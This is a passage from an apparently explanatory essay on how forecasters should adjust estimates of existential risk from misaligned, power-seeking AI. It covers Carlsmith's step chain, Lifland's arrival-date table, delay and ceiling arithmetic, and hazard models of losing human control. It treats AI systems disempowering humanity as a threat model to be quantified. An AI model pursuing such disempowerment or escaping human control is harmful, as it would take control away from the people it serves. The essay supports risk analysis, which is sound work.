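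A discount on forecasts of one milestone can't be applied directly to a decomposition that uses a different one. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters for the probability of each of Carlsmith's steps and, separately, for forecasts about AGI. In May 2023, their median probability was 80% that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 and 40% that AGI would exist by then. The two answers are compatible because the definitions differ, but the gap is surprisingly large.

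For the milestone that Carlsmith used, these forecasters gave a probability of 80%, compared with his 65%. Using their figure would raise the total risk to 6.3% if the later steps stayed the same. A reader who used the 40% AGI forecast would get 3.2% instead, but that forecast is for a different milestone.

The mistake is to leave out every world that has APS systems but no AGI. If any AGI would also count as an APS system, the forecasters gave such worlds a 40% chance. To change the milestone properly, a forecaster has to re-estimate the later steps for AGI, which is probably more dangerous than an APS system that only just qualifies, and then add the risk from APS systems that fall short of AGI. In the extreme case where all of the danger comes from AGI, the conditional risk doubles from 7.9% to 15.8% while the probability of the milestone halves from 80% to 40%, so the total is still 6.3%.

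The end dates have to match too. The same superforecasters gave a 1% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 through Carlsmith's six steps, and a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. The questions differ in deadline, milestone and starting assumption, so dividing one answer by the other would not measure the effect of any single doubt.

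Even people who use the same decomposition may have different milestones in mind. One of Good Judgment's forecasters gave two sets of answers because "strategic awareness" could mean two things. Soares said he was using his own, broader concept of dangerous AI instead of the APS definition, so his 85% and Carlsmith's 65% are forecasts of slightly different events. He said this might account for some of his apparent disagreement with Carlsmith.

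The evidence behind a forecast can also mix different milestones. Carlsmith's data points for step 1 included a probability of more than 65% for "transformative AI" by 2070, from Ajeya Cotra's model, and 54% for "human-machine intelligent parity" by 2040, from the public forecasting site Metaculus. Someone who finds that Cotra's model was too optimistic has a reason to lower the 65%, but not necessarily by the same fraction.

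### Counting one doubt several times

A sceptic might think that AI can't carry out long projects without close supervision, and so discount step 1 by a third. The same doubt could then lead her to lower her estimate for incentives, because nobody would want agents that need constant supervision. She might also reason that such agents would be easy to control, would rarely do great damage and could hardly disempower humanity. If she takes a third off each of the first five steps, the total falls from 5.1% to 0.7%, so a discount of a third removes 87% of the risk.

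Each of these thoughts is reasonable if AI needs constant supervision. But steps 2 to 5 apply to a world where AI systems make and carry out plans and outperform the best humans at some powerful tasks. In that world, her doubt has turned out at least partly wrong.

Some of the doubt may still belong in the later steps. Suppose she thinks AI progress is equally likely to be strong or weak. (All the numbers here are invented.) If progress is strong, there is a 90% chance of APS systems by 2070 and, once they are feasible, a 12% chance of catastrophe. If it is weak, the figures are 30% and 2%. The overall chance of APS systems is then 60%. Since they are three times as likely to appear if progress is strong, their arrival raises the probability of strong progress from 50% to 75%. The conditional risk of catastrophe is therefore 0.75 × 12% + 0.25 × 2% = 9.5%, and the total risk is 0.6 × 9.5%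 = 5.7%.

Now she becomes more sceptical and lowers her probability of strong progress from 50% to 25%. The chance of APS systems falls to 45%. If they do arrive, her probability of strong progress rises to 50%, so the conditional risk is 7% and the total is about 3.2%. Her doubt has legitimately lowered both the chance of APS systems and the conditional risk, by about a quarter each. If she had mistakenly kept her 25% for the steps after APS systems arrived, the conditional risk would have been 4.5% and the total 2%.

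Forgetting to update is also the first error in what critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. The entry *multiple stage fallacy*, which quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best an even chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Even chances at the last two would have given him a 25% chance of winning, but prediction markets gave him 75%. Passing the early stages was evidence about the later ones, and the entry suggests that people find it hard to update far enough when they only imagine such evidence.

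The entry also covers the two other biases Carlsmith had warned of: overlooking alternative routes and being reluctant to give high probabilities. As an example of the first, Trump won enough delegates to avoid the convention fight that Silver had counted as a stage. Yudkowsky concluded that forecasters should not use the method at all.

Carlsmith replied to this objection that a bias in one method does not show that another is better, and that some outcomes do require many things to happen. Besides shortening the argument, he rewrote it in positive form, giving the probability that each step would not happen, and again got about a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. He gave this check little weight because he was by then so used to thinking in terms of the original six steps.

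The objection changes the estimated size of the risk more than it changes the proportional effect of a discount. Suppose a habit of giving moderate answers has made Carlsmith's conditional risk a third of what it should be. Cutting step 1 from 65% to 45% still removes 31% of the total risk if the later steps do not change, but it removes three times as many percentage points as it would under Carlsmith's estimate. That difference matters to anyone deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

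### When success is what needs many steps

Lifland suggested estimating the chance of a good outcome, which treats survival, rather than catastrophe, as the result that needs many things to go right. Soares made a similar point. Lifland compared the problem to a strategy board game, in which players aim for positions from which they can expect to win. In the final position for AI, well-behaved APS systems would be doing a great deal of good, and there would be almost no chance of anyone building a misaligned one. In an intermediate position, the leading developers might have agreed to slow down, with simpler AI systems watching for dangerous ones.

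Lifland thought that Carlsmith's framing leads people to picture one system, or one group of systems, taking over, and to forget how many developers have to avoid disaster. If ten developers each have a 95% chance of keeping their systems under control, and those chances are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is only about 60%. The chances would probably not be fully independent because, as Carlsmith noted, the difficulty of aligning these systems affects every developer.

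To put a discount into a decomposition of this kind, let s be the probability that all the conditions for success hold, given that APS systems are feasible. The risk is then

p × (1 − s).

Suppose s is the chance that three conditions all hold: researchers learn how to align APS systems, every developer either uses their methods or cannot build such systems, and this situation lasts. If each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, s is 51%. With p at 65%, the risk is 32%. Cutting p to 45% lowers the risk to 22%. The proportional fall is 31%, the same as in Carlsmith's chain, because the direct effect does not depend on how the forecaster divides up the rest of the estimate.

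The indirect effects are easier to see in this version. Lifland's intermediate positions rely partly on AI below the APS level to do alignment research and to police more dangerous systems. A sceptic who expects less from AI in general should expect less of this help too. If she lowers each of the first two conditions from 80% to 60%, s falls to 29%, and the risk with p at 45% rises back to 32%. In Carlsmith's chain, she would have to make the same adjustment by raising the figures for alignment difficulty and disempowerment, which she could easily overlook while looking for reasons to lower them.

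The two approaches also differ on what happens if nobody can build an APS system by 2070. In Carlsmith's arithmetic, this counts as avoiding catastrophe. Lifland's final position requires more, since somebody could still build a misaligned system in 2071. A delay past 2070 therefore postpones the need to meet his conditions, unless AI can never reach the APS level, in which case the danger they guard against doesn't arise.

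A chain of conditions for success can mislead in the opposite direction from Carlsmith's chain, as the title of *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* suggests. When any one failure is enough for catastrophe, each extra condition with a moderate probability makes the risk look higher. Six conditions at 80% each leave only a 26% chance of success. A sceptic can guard against both biases by applying the same discount to both chains. If the risk falls by a third in one chain but hardly at all in the other, she has probably changed a later step in one but not its counterpart.

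## Working a delay through the estimate

A sceptic may accept that AI will eventually reach the milestone but think that forecasters expect it too early. How this changes a risk estimate depends on which years the estimate covers and whether a later arrival would be safer. Carlsmith's chain applies the same conditional risk to any arrival up to 2070, so it can't show how the risk changes with the arrival date.

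### Dated risk and eventual risk

Divide the future into periods. Let w be the probability that AI reaches the milestone in a given period, and q the probability of catastrophe if it does. The dated risk, or the probability of catastrophe by a stated year, is the sum over the n periods up to that year:

w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ.

Continuing the sum through all later periods gives the eventual risk, the probability of catastrophe at any date. A delay moves the weights w to later periods without changing their total. (The formula counts a catastrophe in the period when the milestone arrives. The catastrophe itself could come some years afterwards, so the sum slightly overstates the risk by any given year.)

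In 2022, Eli Lifland published figures of this kind for AGI. He put the overall chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 50% and gave a conditional risk and a weight for each of five arrival periods. He called the exercise exploratory, and his timelines have changed since, so the table illustrates the arithmetic and is not a current forecast. The last two columns move every weight one period later.

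| Arrival of AGI | Conditional risk | Weight | Contribution to risk | Weight after delay | Contribution after delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 1% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 2025–2030 | 60% | 8% | 4.8% | 1% | 0.6% |
| 2030–2040 | 55% | 28% | 15.4% | 8% | 4.4% |
| 2040–2060 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 28% | 14.0% |
| After 2060 | 45% | 38% | 17.1% | 63% | 28.4% |
| **Total by 2060** | | 62% | 33.4% | 37% | 19.0% |
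| **Total at any date** | | 100% | 50.5% | 100% | 47.4% |

The delay cuts the estimated risk by 2060 from 33.4% to 19.0%, a relative fall of 43%, but cuts the eventual risk only from 50.5% to 47.4%, a relative fall of 6%. Most of the risk removed from the 2060 figure moves to later years. A long enough delay would reduce the 2060 figure to zero, but on Lifland's figures no delay could bring the eventual risk below 45%, the conditional risk he gave for the latest arrivals.

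The break-even rule also has different results for the risk from AGI arriving by 2060 and for the eventual risk. The delay lowers the chance of AGI by 2060 from 62% to 37%, so the first risk falls unless the conditional risk for those arrivals rises by a factor of almost 1.7, from about 54% to 90%. The delay does not lower the chance that AGI ever arrives, so the eventual risk would rise if waiting made AI even slightly more dangerous on average.

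Moving every arrival one period later is a crude way to model a delay, because the periods differ in length. It delays a typical arrival in the late 2020s by seven or eight years and one in the 2030s by about fifteen. If we instead assume that arrivals are spread evenly within each period and delay them all by ten years, the risk by 2060 falls to 25.2% and the eventual risk to 47.9%. The last period has no end, so delaying an arrival already in it doesn't lower its risk in the table.

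The table also has no row for AGI never arriving. The weights add up to 100%, so any chance that it never arrives is included in the 38% for after 2060. If 10 of those 38 points were for AGI never arriving, the eventual risk would be 4.5 points lower with or without the delay, and the delay would still reduce it by only about 3 points.

Carlsmith's 5% is the risk of catastrophe by 2070, and he noted that a later deadline would raise it. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers, or their children, could expect to live to see whether his claims came true. That is a good reason to set a deadline, but a catastrophe in 2071 would destroy just as much of humanity's future. Suppose APS systems have a 90% chance of ever becoming feasible, and his conditional risk of 7.9% applies whenever that happens. The eventual risk is then 7.1%. A delay that lowers the chance of APS systems becoming feasible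 by 2070 from 65% to 45% lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2070 from 5.1% to 3.6%, but leaves the eventual risk at 7.1%.

### Why the conditional risk changes with the date

Lifland arrived at his falling figures by asking how humanity might succeed. He gave a 10% chance to alignment being fairly easy, so that common-sense precautions are enough, and thought the date would make little difference in that case. He gave 20% to researchers solving the problem through hard technical work, probably with a lot of help from weaker AI systems. Extra years would help them, but perhaps less than proportionally, because a longer wait might not include more time with strong systems. He gave a final 20% to success that also requires governments and companies to coordinate and slow down. He was unsure whether a later date would help or hurt in this case, because it probably means more warning shots, but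 the developers leading the race by then might not be concerned about alignment at all.

A delay provides the years it takes to negotiate a treaty or build a competent regulator, but institutions don't improve automatically with time. If weak systems misbehave for a decade without doing much harm, people may get used to it and stop preparing for anything worse.

To put numbers on the trade-off, the safety writer Stephen McAleese guessed in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) that a superintelligent AI built that year would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He placed this between the 90% or more he would expect if nobody had worked on alignment and the 10% that Toby Ord gave for this century on the assumption that humanity makes a serious effort. He then guessed that each year of alignment research would lower the risk by about one percentage point,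 which amounts to assuming that the problem takes fifty years to solve.

He compared this gain with the other dangers humanity faces while it waits, since an aligned superintelligence could probably protect people from most of them. Using Ord's estimates, he put existential risk from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes at about 1 in 10,000 per century, and from nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each. Adding other environmental damage and pandemics brings the total to about 0.003% a year, roughly 1/300 of the gain from a year of alignment research. If these were the only other dangers, he wrote, humanity could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without accumulating much risk.

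New technologies change this result. Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and other dangers from future inventions add up to about 8% this century, nearly as much as his 10% for AI. Spread evenly over the century, that is 0.08 percentage points a year, far below McAleese's one point. But the danger will probably be concentrated around particular inventions, and alignment research will yield less once researchers have solved the easier problems. McAleese concluded that a one-year delay might well be worthwhile, but a delay of centuries probably would not.

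These dangers count toward total existential risk, not the risk from AI. An engineered plague that wiped out humanity in 2050 would lower the eventual risk from AI, since AI could no longer be the cause. Anyone who delays the milestone in an AI risk estimate and sees the figure fall should therefore check whether the world has become safer or another disaster has simply come first.

Waiting may also make AI more dangerous. McAleese worried about a hardware overhang, in which computing power becomes so cheap and plentiful before anyone builds superintelligence that many groups can afford to build it. Small teams might have no safety staff, and many developers would be harder to coordinate or inspect than a few. A war between major powers during the extra years, even one that humanity survived, could destroy the cooperation that a careful transition needs. People could also misuse existing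 systems in the meantime.

A forecast date alone is weak evidence of how hard developers are competing. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward, but the effect on the risk at arrival changes sign when the number of firms passes a critical level. Beyond that level, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Two forecasters who both expect scarcer money and later AGI could therefore reasonably disagree about whether this makes AGI safer, because they expect different numbers of competitors.

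### When alignment may come before catastrophe

Froolow, who builds models in health economics, objected that Carlsmith's chain doesn't include timing. It gives the probability that a series of events ends in catastrophe, but it doesn't account for the possibility that something else happens first and ends the danger.

Froolow rebuilt the chain as a race between three outcomes: a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, an unrelated catastrophe, and a solution to alignment good enough to remove the danger. Each step has a duration as well as a probability. The model draws the durations from a 2022 survey of people concerned with AI risk, runs the race thousands of times, and records which outcome comes first. The step probabilities stay at their survey averages in every run, so any change in the result comes from the timing.

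Including timing in the estimate lowered the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI from 9.8% to 6.7%, a drop of almost a third. The risk fell because about a fifth of the survey respondents expected alignment to be solved before a catastrophe, and the estimate without timing ignores those cases. The medians don't show this, because the median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, a few years before the median date for solving alignment, 2060. Not all of the 3.1-point drop represents added safety, since much of the probability moved to nuclear war, totalitarian rule and other bad outcomes.

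Moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk from out-of-control AI, since researchers had longer to solve alignment first. This result depends on treating alignment as a single discovery that removes all the risk at once. If each new generation of systems needs its own solution, solving alignment for one generation won't remove the risk from the next. Froolow also assumed that AI would certainly arrive by 2070, so the 6.7% estimate can't replace Carlsmith's total, which allows for a 35% chance that AI won't arrive by then.

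The three sets of figures imply very different gains from a year's delay. McAleese assumed that it lowers risk by one percentage point. Lifland's conditional risk falls by 0.3 to 0.7 points a year, measured between the midpoints of neighbouring periods. Froolow calculated that a year's delay raises the chance of a good future by about 0.1 points, but had little confidence in the number. The gains are closer together as proportions of each risk estimate, because Froolow began from a much lower risk. At the start, each extra year removes about 2% of McAleese's risk, 1.5% of Froolow's and 1% of Lifland's.

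At those rates, a delay would have to last 17 years for McAleese and about 22 for Froolow to reduce the conditional risk by a third. Lifland's figures fall by at most a quarter, from 60% for 2025–2030 to 45%. All these rates are guesses from 2022 about research on systems that nobody had yet built, and their rough agreement may only reflect similar intuitions among people in the same community.

### State hazard and step hazard

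The extra time may also come after AI has become dangerous. Progress might reach the milestone on schedule and then slow down, so that people spend longer living with systems that can already do great harm. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that faster development means less time at each level of technology. If a risky technology already exists, stopping technological growth is also unsafe, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that total risk is typically lowest when the growth rate is above zero.

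An economic model of the last stage of AI development shows how this affects a delay. The model, from Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), covers the period from full coding automation to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its inputs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control. Gan treats these numbers as judgements and does not try to estimate them. Others put the danger much lower, and surveys of AI researchers have given medians of 5% to 10%.

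The model has two sources of danger, a distinction that comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State hazard builds up for every month that a system of a given capability is in use. Step hazard comes from each advance to a more capable system, whose properties nobody yet knows, and depends on how far capability rises and not on how long the rise takes. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces both. The danger at any moment is

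hazard per month = (state hazard per month + step hazard per unit of capability × units gained per month) × e^(−S).

Adding these monthly hazards over the whole period gives a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H).

A probability of 75% corresponds to an H of ln 4, or about 1.39. Gan assumes that half of this, about 0.69, comes from state hazard and half from step hazard.

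Suppose development takes twice as long at every level of capability. (These figures are illustrative and don't come from Gan's simulations.) The world then spends twice as many months with each system, so the state hazard doubles to 1.39. The step hazard stays at 0.69 because AI makes the same advances. If the extra time adds no protection, H rises to 2.08 and the probability of catastrophe to 87.5%. If the extra time produces enough safety knowledge to halve both hazards, H falls to 1.04 and the probability to 64.6%.

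| Share of the original hazard that is state hazard | Full speed | Half speed, no added protection | Half speed, protection halves all hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Half | 75% | 87.5% | 64.6% |
| All | 75% | 93.8% | 75% |

With an even split, halving the pace reduces the risk only if the extra time removes more than a third of the hazard. That threshold does not depend on the 75%. An initial estimate of a 10% probability of catastrophe would rise to 14.6% at half speed without added protection and fall to 7.6% with it.

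Whether researchers could reach that threshold depends on how much hazard safety research removes, which nobody has measured. Gan inferred a figure from another judgement by the AI Futures Project, that a safety regime that added about a year would cut the 75% to about 40%. The model treats that year as a pause at the start of the period. To produce the 40%, each month of research at the usual level has to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. Twelve such months cut the original hazard of 1.39 to 0.49, and the hazard from waiting adds less than 0.02. Because the 40% is an input, the model is not independent evidence that a pause would work so well.

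In the model, the timing of extra months matters as much as their number. On the full-speed path, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, when capability rises fastest and the systems are strongest. A month's pause at the beginning adds little danger, because the first systems are not very dangerous, and the knowledge gained helps protect against everything that follows. With safety research at its usual level, a pause stops being worthwhile after about month 16, because the existing system is by then dangerous to keep running and new knowledge can reduce only the little hazard that remains.

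A delay can raise or lower risk depending on its form, even if nobody learns anything from it. If safety research achieves nothing in Gan's scenario, a one-year pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and AI then passes through the dangerous levels more quickly. A steady limit on capability research that uses the same year of delay raises the probability by 5.4 points, because the world spends longer at each dangerous level. This result assumes that when AI advances twice as fast, step hazard accumulates exactly twice as fast. If faster progress makes each advance more dangerous, the accumulated computing power could increase the risk, as McAleese feared.

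A discount on research effort also differs from a discount on pace. In a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), halving the share of computing power that goes to capability research delays the end of the period from 18 months to only 22.1, because the slower laboratory reaches each later stage with more computing power than it would have had at full speed. A sceptic who expects companies to put half as much into research as forecasters assume should therefore lengthen this part of the forecast by about a quarter rather than double it.

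Most capability sceptics expect the delay to come before Gan's period begins. If coding automation arrives five years late and everything afterwards takes the usual 18 months, the model's probability of catastrophe stays at 75% unless people use the five years to prepare. The model's reduction of 8.3% a month does not apply to those years, because it describes research on systems that can already do all of a company's programming, which researchers would not yet have. Sixty months at that rate would cut the probability from 75% to under 1%, whereas five years at McAleese's rate removes only five points.

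### Learning that progress is slow and slowing it down

Lifland's table shows how dangerous he expected AGI to be if it arrived in each period. Moving the weights is the right calculation for someone who has become convinced that AI is further off, but the table doesn't show the effect of a deliberate pause, which could be larger or smaller. A world that gets AGI after 2060 probably differs from one that gets it in 2028 in many ways, including how difficult AGI was to build and what kind of system it turned out to be, and a pause might not produce those differences.

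For the convinced sceptic, how much a delay helps safety research depends on why progress is slow. If money and computing power run short while the methods stay the same, researchers would have extra years with systems like the ones that eventually become dangerous, and most of what they learned would still apply. But if someone first has to invent new methods, as Yann LeCun expects, much of today's safety research on language models could become irrelevant. McAleese similarly argues that safety research on current methods is more likely to be useful if timelines are short. Some alignment research doesn't depend on how a system is built, so it would still apply under new methods.

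In Gan's model, a one-year pause at the start, with the freed computing power going to safety research, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15% if all the knowledge carries over to later systems. If only half of it survives until the end of the period, the probability falls to about 31%. That loss happens within 18 months of development by broadly similar methods. More knowledge could be lost over several decades if the methods change.

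A deliberate slowdown usually keeps the methods the same, so present safety work is more likely to carry over. It can also be timed for when it helps safety research most. Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that this research may advance fastest just after AGI becomes technically possible, when researchers can test the actual system and use its help. In some of his scenarios, it is best to hurry to that point and then pause. But his calculations weigh AI risk against deaths from ageing and disease among people now alive, and he leaves the question of which timing would minimise existential risk for future work. So we can't use his recommended dates to decide how the conditional risk should change in an estimate like Lifland's.

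But a deliberate slowdown can be much harder to prolong than a delay caused by difficult technology, which slows every developer. If one country holds back, its rivals continue. The AI Futures Project estimates that the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped, so Gan allows a regulator at most twelve months of delay. Gan also caps the monthly danger at close to the project's example of 1% per company. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the fitted figure, no policy in the model can keep the danger under the cap within that year. The twelve-month limit doesn't apply to the delay expected by a sceptic who thinks AI is twenty years further off than forecasters say. If she is right about the reason for that delay, nobody can end it by defecting from an agreement.

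She still has to decide how much those twenty years would reduce the risk from AI once it arrives. If she expects a new method to make today's safety research useless and institutions not to improve, she should move each arrival weight later along with its original conditional risk. In Lifland's table, moving every weight one period later lowers the risk by 2060 from 33.4% to 20.9% but leaves the eventual risk at 50.5%.

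## Working a lower ceiling through the estimate

A ceiling can lower the eventual risk much further than a delay can, because some of the danger never arrives. How far the risk falls depends on where the ceiling is. The first step in Carlsmith's chain requires systems that beat the best humans at some powerful tasks, while the fifth requires systems that can permanently disempower nearly everyone despite resistance. The ceiling may lie below both levels or between them.

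### Where the ceiling lies

A ceiling below the APS level makes step 1 false and reduces the 5.1% estimate to zero, since every later step assumes that APS systems are feasible. An APS system needs advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness, so a permanent limit on any one of them is enough. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes a future in which AI gets better at coding and mathematics but can't chain tasks together towards a larger goal. Such an AI might prove theorems that no mathematician could and still not meet the planning requirement.

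A ceiling at today's level removes step 1 only if today's systems fall short of that definition. Using information up to October 2025, Hobbs and colleagues judged AI to be much weaker than people at monitoring and correcting its own reasoning, especially on long tasks, which suggests it fell short on planning. Someone who thinks the best systems of 2026 already qualify would raise step 1 to 100%. The ceiling would then lower the risk only through the later steps. If it cut the disempowerment step from 40% to 15%, for example, the total risk would be 3.0%.

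A ceiling at the level of human experts would still let AI surpass people by doing the same intellectual work faster, more accurately or on a larger scale. It rules out only work that no person can do. For illustration, suppose a developer runs 100,000 copies of a system as good as a leading engineer, and each copy works ten times as fast as a person and never stops. In a week, each copy does as much as 42 people working 40 hours, so together they do the work of 4.2 million engineers. Their results would fall short of that, because experiments take time and many copies would be waiting for the same equipment. Extra copies also help only if each one is good enough for the task, as Soares's comparison of software engineers with six-year-olds suggests. But Carlsmith's definition lets several systems qualify together, so this workforce could count as an APS system even if no single copy did.

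If AI surpasses experts in only a few fields, the risk depends on which fields. AI became superhuman at Go without gaining any power over people. But a system with superhuman hacking skills, along with the planning and awareness Carlsmith requires, might cause a trillion dollars of damage. It might still lack the engineering, military and political skills to take control and keep it. In another future the OECD paper describes, AI excels at digital work but handles physical objects no better than the systems of late 2024. It would need people, or machinery that people had already automated, to run power stations and factories.

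A ceiling above the APS level therefore does not change the 65% estimate for timelines and mainly lowers the estimate for disempowerment. The reduced disempowerment figures in this table are illustrative.

| Ceiling | Timelines | Disempowerment | Total risk by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 40% | 5.1% |
| Expert level, with many fast copies | 65% | 30% | 3.9% |
| Above experts in a few fields | 65% | 15% | 1.9% |
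| Below the APS level | 0% | does not arise | 0% |

The 15% may be too low, since the ceiling would also weaken defensive AI. It could also include the same doubt twice, because Carlsmith's 40% already accounts for systems that only just meet the definition.

### Allowing for doubt about the ceiling

Few sceptics are certain that a ceiling exists. Let k be the credence, or probability, that a person gives to a binding ceiling, meaning one that holds AI below a level the original estimate allowed it to reach. Let R be the risk without that ceiling and r the risk that remains under it, for instance from weaker systems. The new estimate is

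R′ = (1 − k)R + k·r.

A 30% credence that AI capability will stop short of the APS level lowers Carlsmith's total risk estimate from 5.1% to 3.6%. If the ceiling instead leaves AI ahead of experts in a few fields, the same credence lowers the estimate only to 4.2%.

To cut the estimated risk tenfold, a person needs at least 90% credence in the ceiling, even if no risk remains under it. If the risk under the ceiling is a twentieth of the risk without it, the necessary credence is about 95%, and if it is a tenth, only certainty is enough. A ceiling that leaves AI above experts in a few fields can't produce a tenfold cut at any credence, because the risk under it is 1.9%, more than a third of the 5.1% without it.

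Estimating the risk from a best guess about the ceiling is therefore a mistake. If someone is 60% confident that AI will never reach the APS level, 40% of the original risk, or 2.1%, remains. All of it comes from the possibility that their best guess is wrong, so an estimate based only on that guess would put the risk at zero.

A person who is unsure where the ceiling lies can give each possible level a credence and add up the results. With 20% on a ceiling below the APS level, 30% on one that leaves AI ahead of experts in a few fields, and 50% on no relevant ceiling, the total is

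0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 1.9% + 0.5 × 5.1% = 3.1%.

The original forecast may already include some chance of a ceiling. Carlsmith's 35% chance that APS systems won't arrive by 2070 covers every reason they might not, including permanent limits. If a forecaster had already given 10% to a ceiling below the APS level and now gives it 30%, she should multiply her total by 0.7 ÷ 0.9, which cuts it by 22% rather than 30%.

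A ceiling changes Lifland's table of AGI arrival dates differently from the delay discussed above. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI never reaches AGI, and that AI below that level causes no catastrophe, so r is 0. If the ceiling is equally likely to prevent an early arrival and a late one, every weight in the table falls by 30%.

| | Original | Delay of one period | 30% chance of a ceiling | Both |
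|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk by 2060 | 33.4% | 19.0% | 23.3% | 13.3% |
| Eventual risk | 50.5% | 47.4% | 35.3% | 33.1% |

The ceiling cuts both risks by 30%, while the delay mainly cuts the first. A reader who saw only the 2060 figures would think the delay was more reassuring than the ceiling.

The two cuts are equal only because the ceiling removes the same share of probability from every period. Some people think that if AGI arrives at all, present methods will produce it within a couple of decades. For them, a ceiling mostly removes late arrivals. If all 30 points come from the 38% probability of arrival after 2060, the risk by 2060 stays at 33.4% and the eventual risk falls to about 37%.

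### When a plateau is only a delay

The formula assumes that the ceiling is permanent. If current methods stop improving but another method later reaches the milestone, the plateau only delays it. LeCun, for example, doubts language models but expects a different method to succeed. The credence k is therefore the probability that current methods stop short of the milestone, multiplied by the probability that, if they do, no other method ever reaches it.

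Suppose a sceptic puts the first probability at 80% and the second at 25%, so her k is 20%. She gives another 60% to a future in which current methods fail and a later one succeeds, and the last 20% to current methods succeeding on schedule. If the later method arrives one period behind the dates in Lifland's table, the risk by 2060 is 18.1% and the eventual risk is 38.5%. If she mistakenly entered her 80% as k, she would get 6.7% and 10.1%, and the eventual risk would be about a quarter of what her beliefs imply.

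Public discussion of plateaus often concerns the next few years. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, presents four OECD scenarios for AI in 2030. The OECD paper illustrates each scenario with the length of software task that AI would complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a person. It counts a day as 24 hours of work, so a task it lists as two days long would take a person more than a normal working week.

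| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Software tasks at 50% success | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | About as capable as in 2025 | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator | 24 days | Moore's law for computer chips |
| Progress accelerates | Equal to or better than people at most or all mental work | More than a month | DNA sequencing |

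In the stall scenario, companies keep making AI easier to use and building it into more products, but the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They know a great deal and can do some university-level mathematics, yet they still make up facts. They remember things only by keeping notes and taking in a lot of text at once. They can't reliably learn new skills from their work, and they lose track of long tasks, so people have to give them detailed instructions and check the results.

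For this scenario, Hobbs and colleagues assumed that AI would stop at double the task lengths already observed. The resulting system is very uneven. It can answer scientific questions that would take an expert a whole day, but it can only do computer-use tasks that would take a person about three minutes. For the scenario in which progress continues, they assumed that the length of the software tasks AI can complete would keep doubling every seven months. In the slower scenario, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, and in the fastest one it takes 10% less time.

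The evidence for a stall in 2025 was mixed. In one public ranking, users did not prefer GPT-4.5, which OpenAI marketed as its largest model, to an updated GPT-4o that cost a fifteenth as much for the same amount of text. But GPT-5 completed 26-minute software tasks with 80% success, compared with 2-minute tasks for GPT-4o. Progress has also come from better methods. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, accounted for more than a tenth of that gain, and many other advances contributed to the rest.

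The OECD paper gives no probabilities for its scenarios. The experts it consulted mostly expected progress to slow or to continue, though some found a stall plausible. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* sorts its five scenarios by whether progress slows, continues or takes off, and does not include a stall.

Even if AI stalled until 2030, that would not show that it had reached a permanent ceiling. Most of the causes of a stall in the OECD paper could end. Investment can recover, and a government can repeal a policy that holds AI back. If training larger models stops working, that limits only that method, and a shortage of new ideas ends when someone has one. Electricity supply may start to limit the growth of training runs around 2030, but that would slow further progress without reducing what AI can already do.

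The speed of passenger planes levelled off at about 500 knots because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, which made faster planes impractical. Military aircraft fly much faster, so the limit on passenger planes is cost. Carlsmith's first step requires APS systems to be both possible and financially feasible, so a similar cost limit on AI would count as a ceiling in his argument for as long as it lasted.

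Someone who gives a permanent ceiling a 30% chance and otherwise accepts Lifland's dates should raise that credence only to 32% if 2030 passes without AGI, because those dates give AGI just a 9% chance of arriving before 2030 if there is no ceiling. If 2060 passes without AGI, the credence should rise to 53%. A visible halt in test scores would be stronger evidence than the absence of AGI alone, but a temporary plateau would produce the same halt.

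Slower progress may also make little difference by 2070, Carlsmith's deadline. Hobbs and colleagues calculate that AI could reach the level of their fastest scenario in 2034 if each doubling took only 3% less time than the last, and by 2037 if doublings did not speed up at all. Both dates are well before 2070. Some of the experts they consulted expected progress to be slow until 2030 and AI to reach that level in a later decade. Others doubted that AI would match people even within several decades, and only this second group has a reason to raise k.

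### Ceilings that AI has already passed

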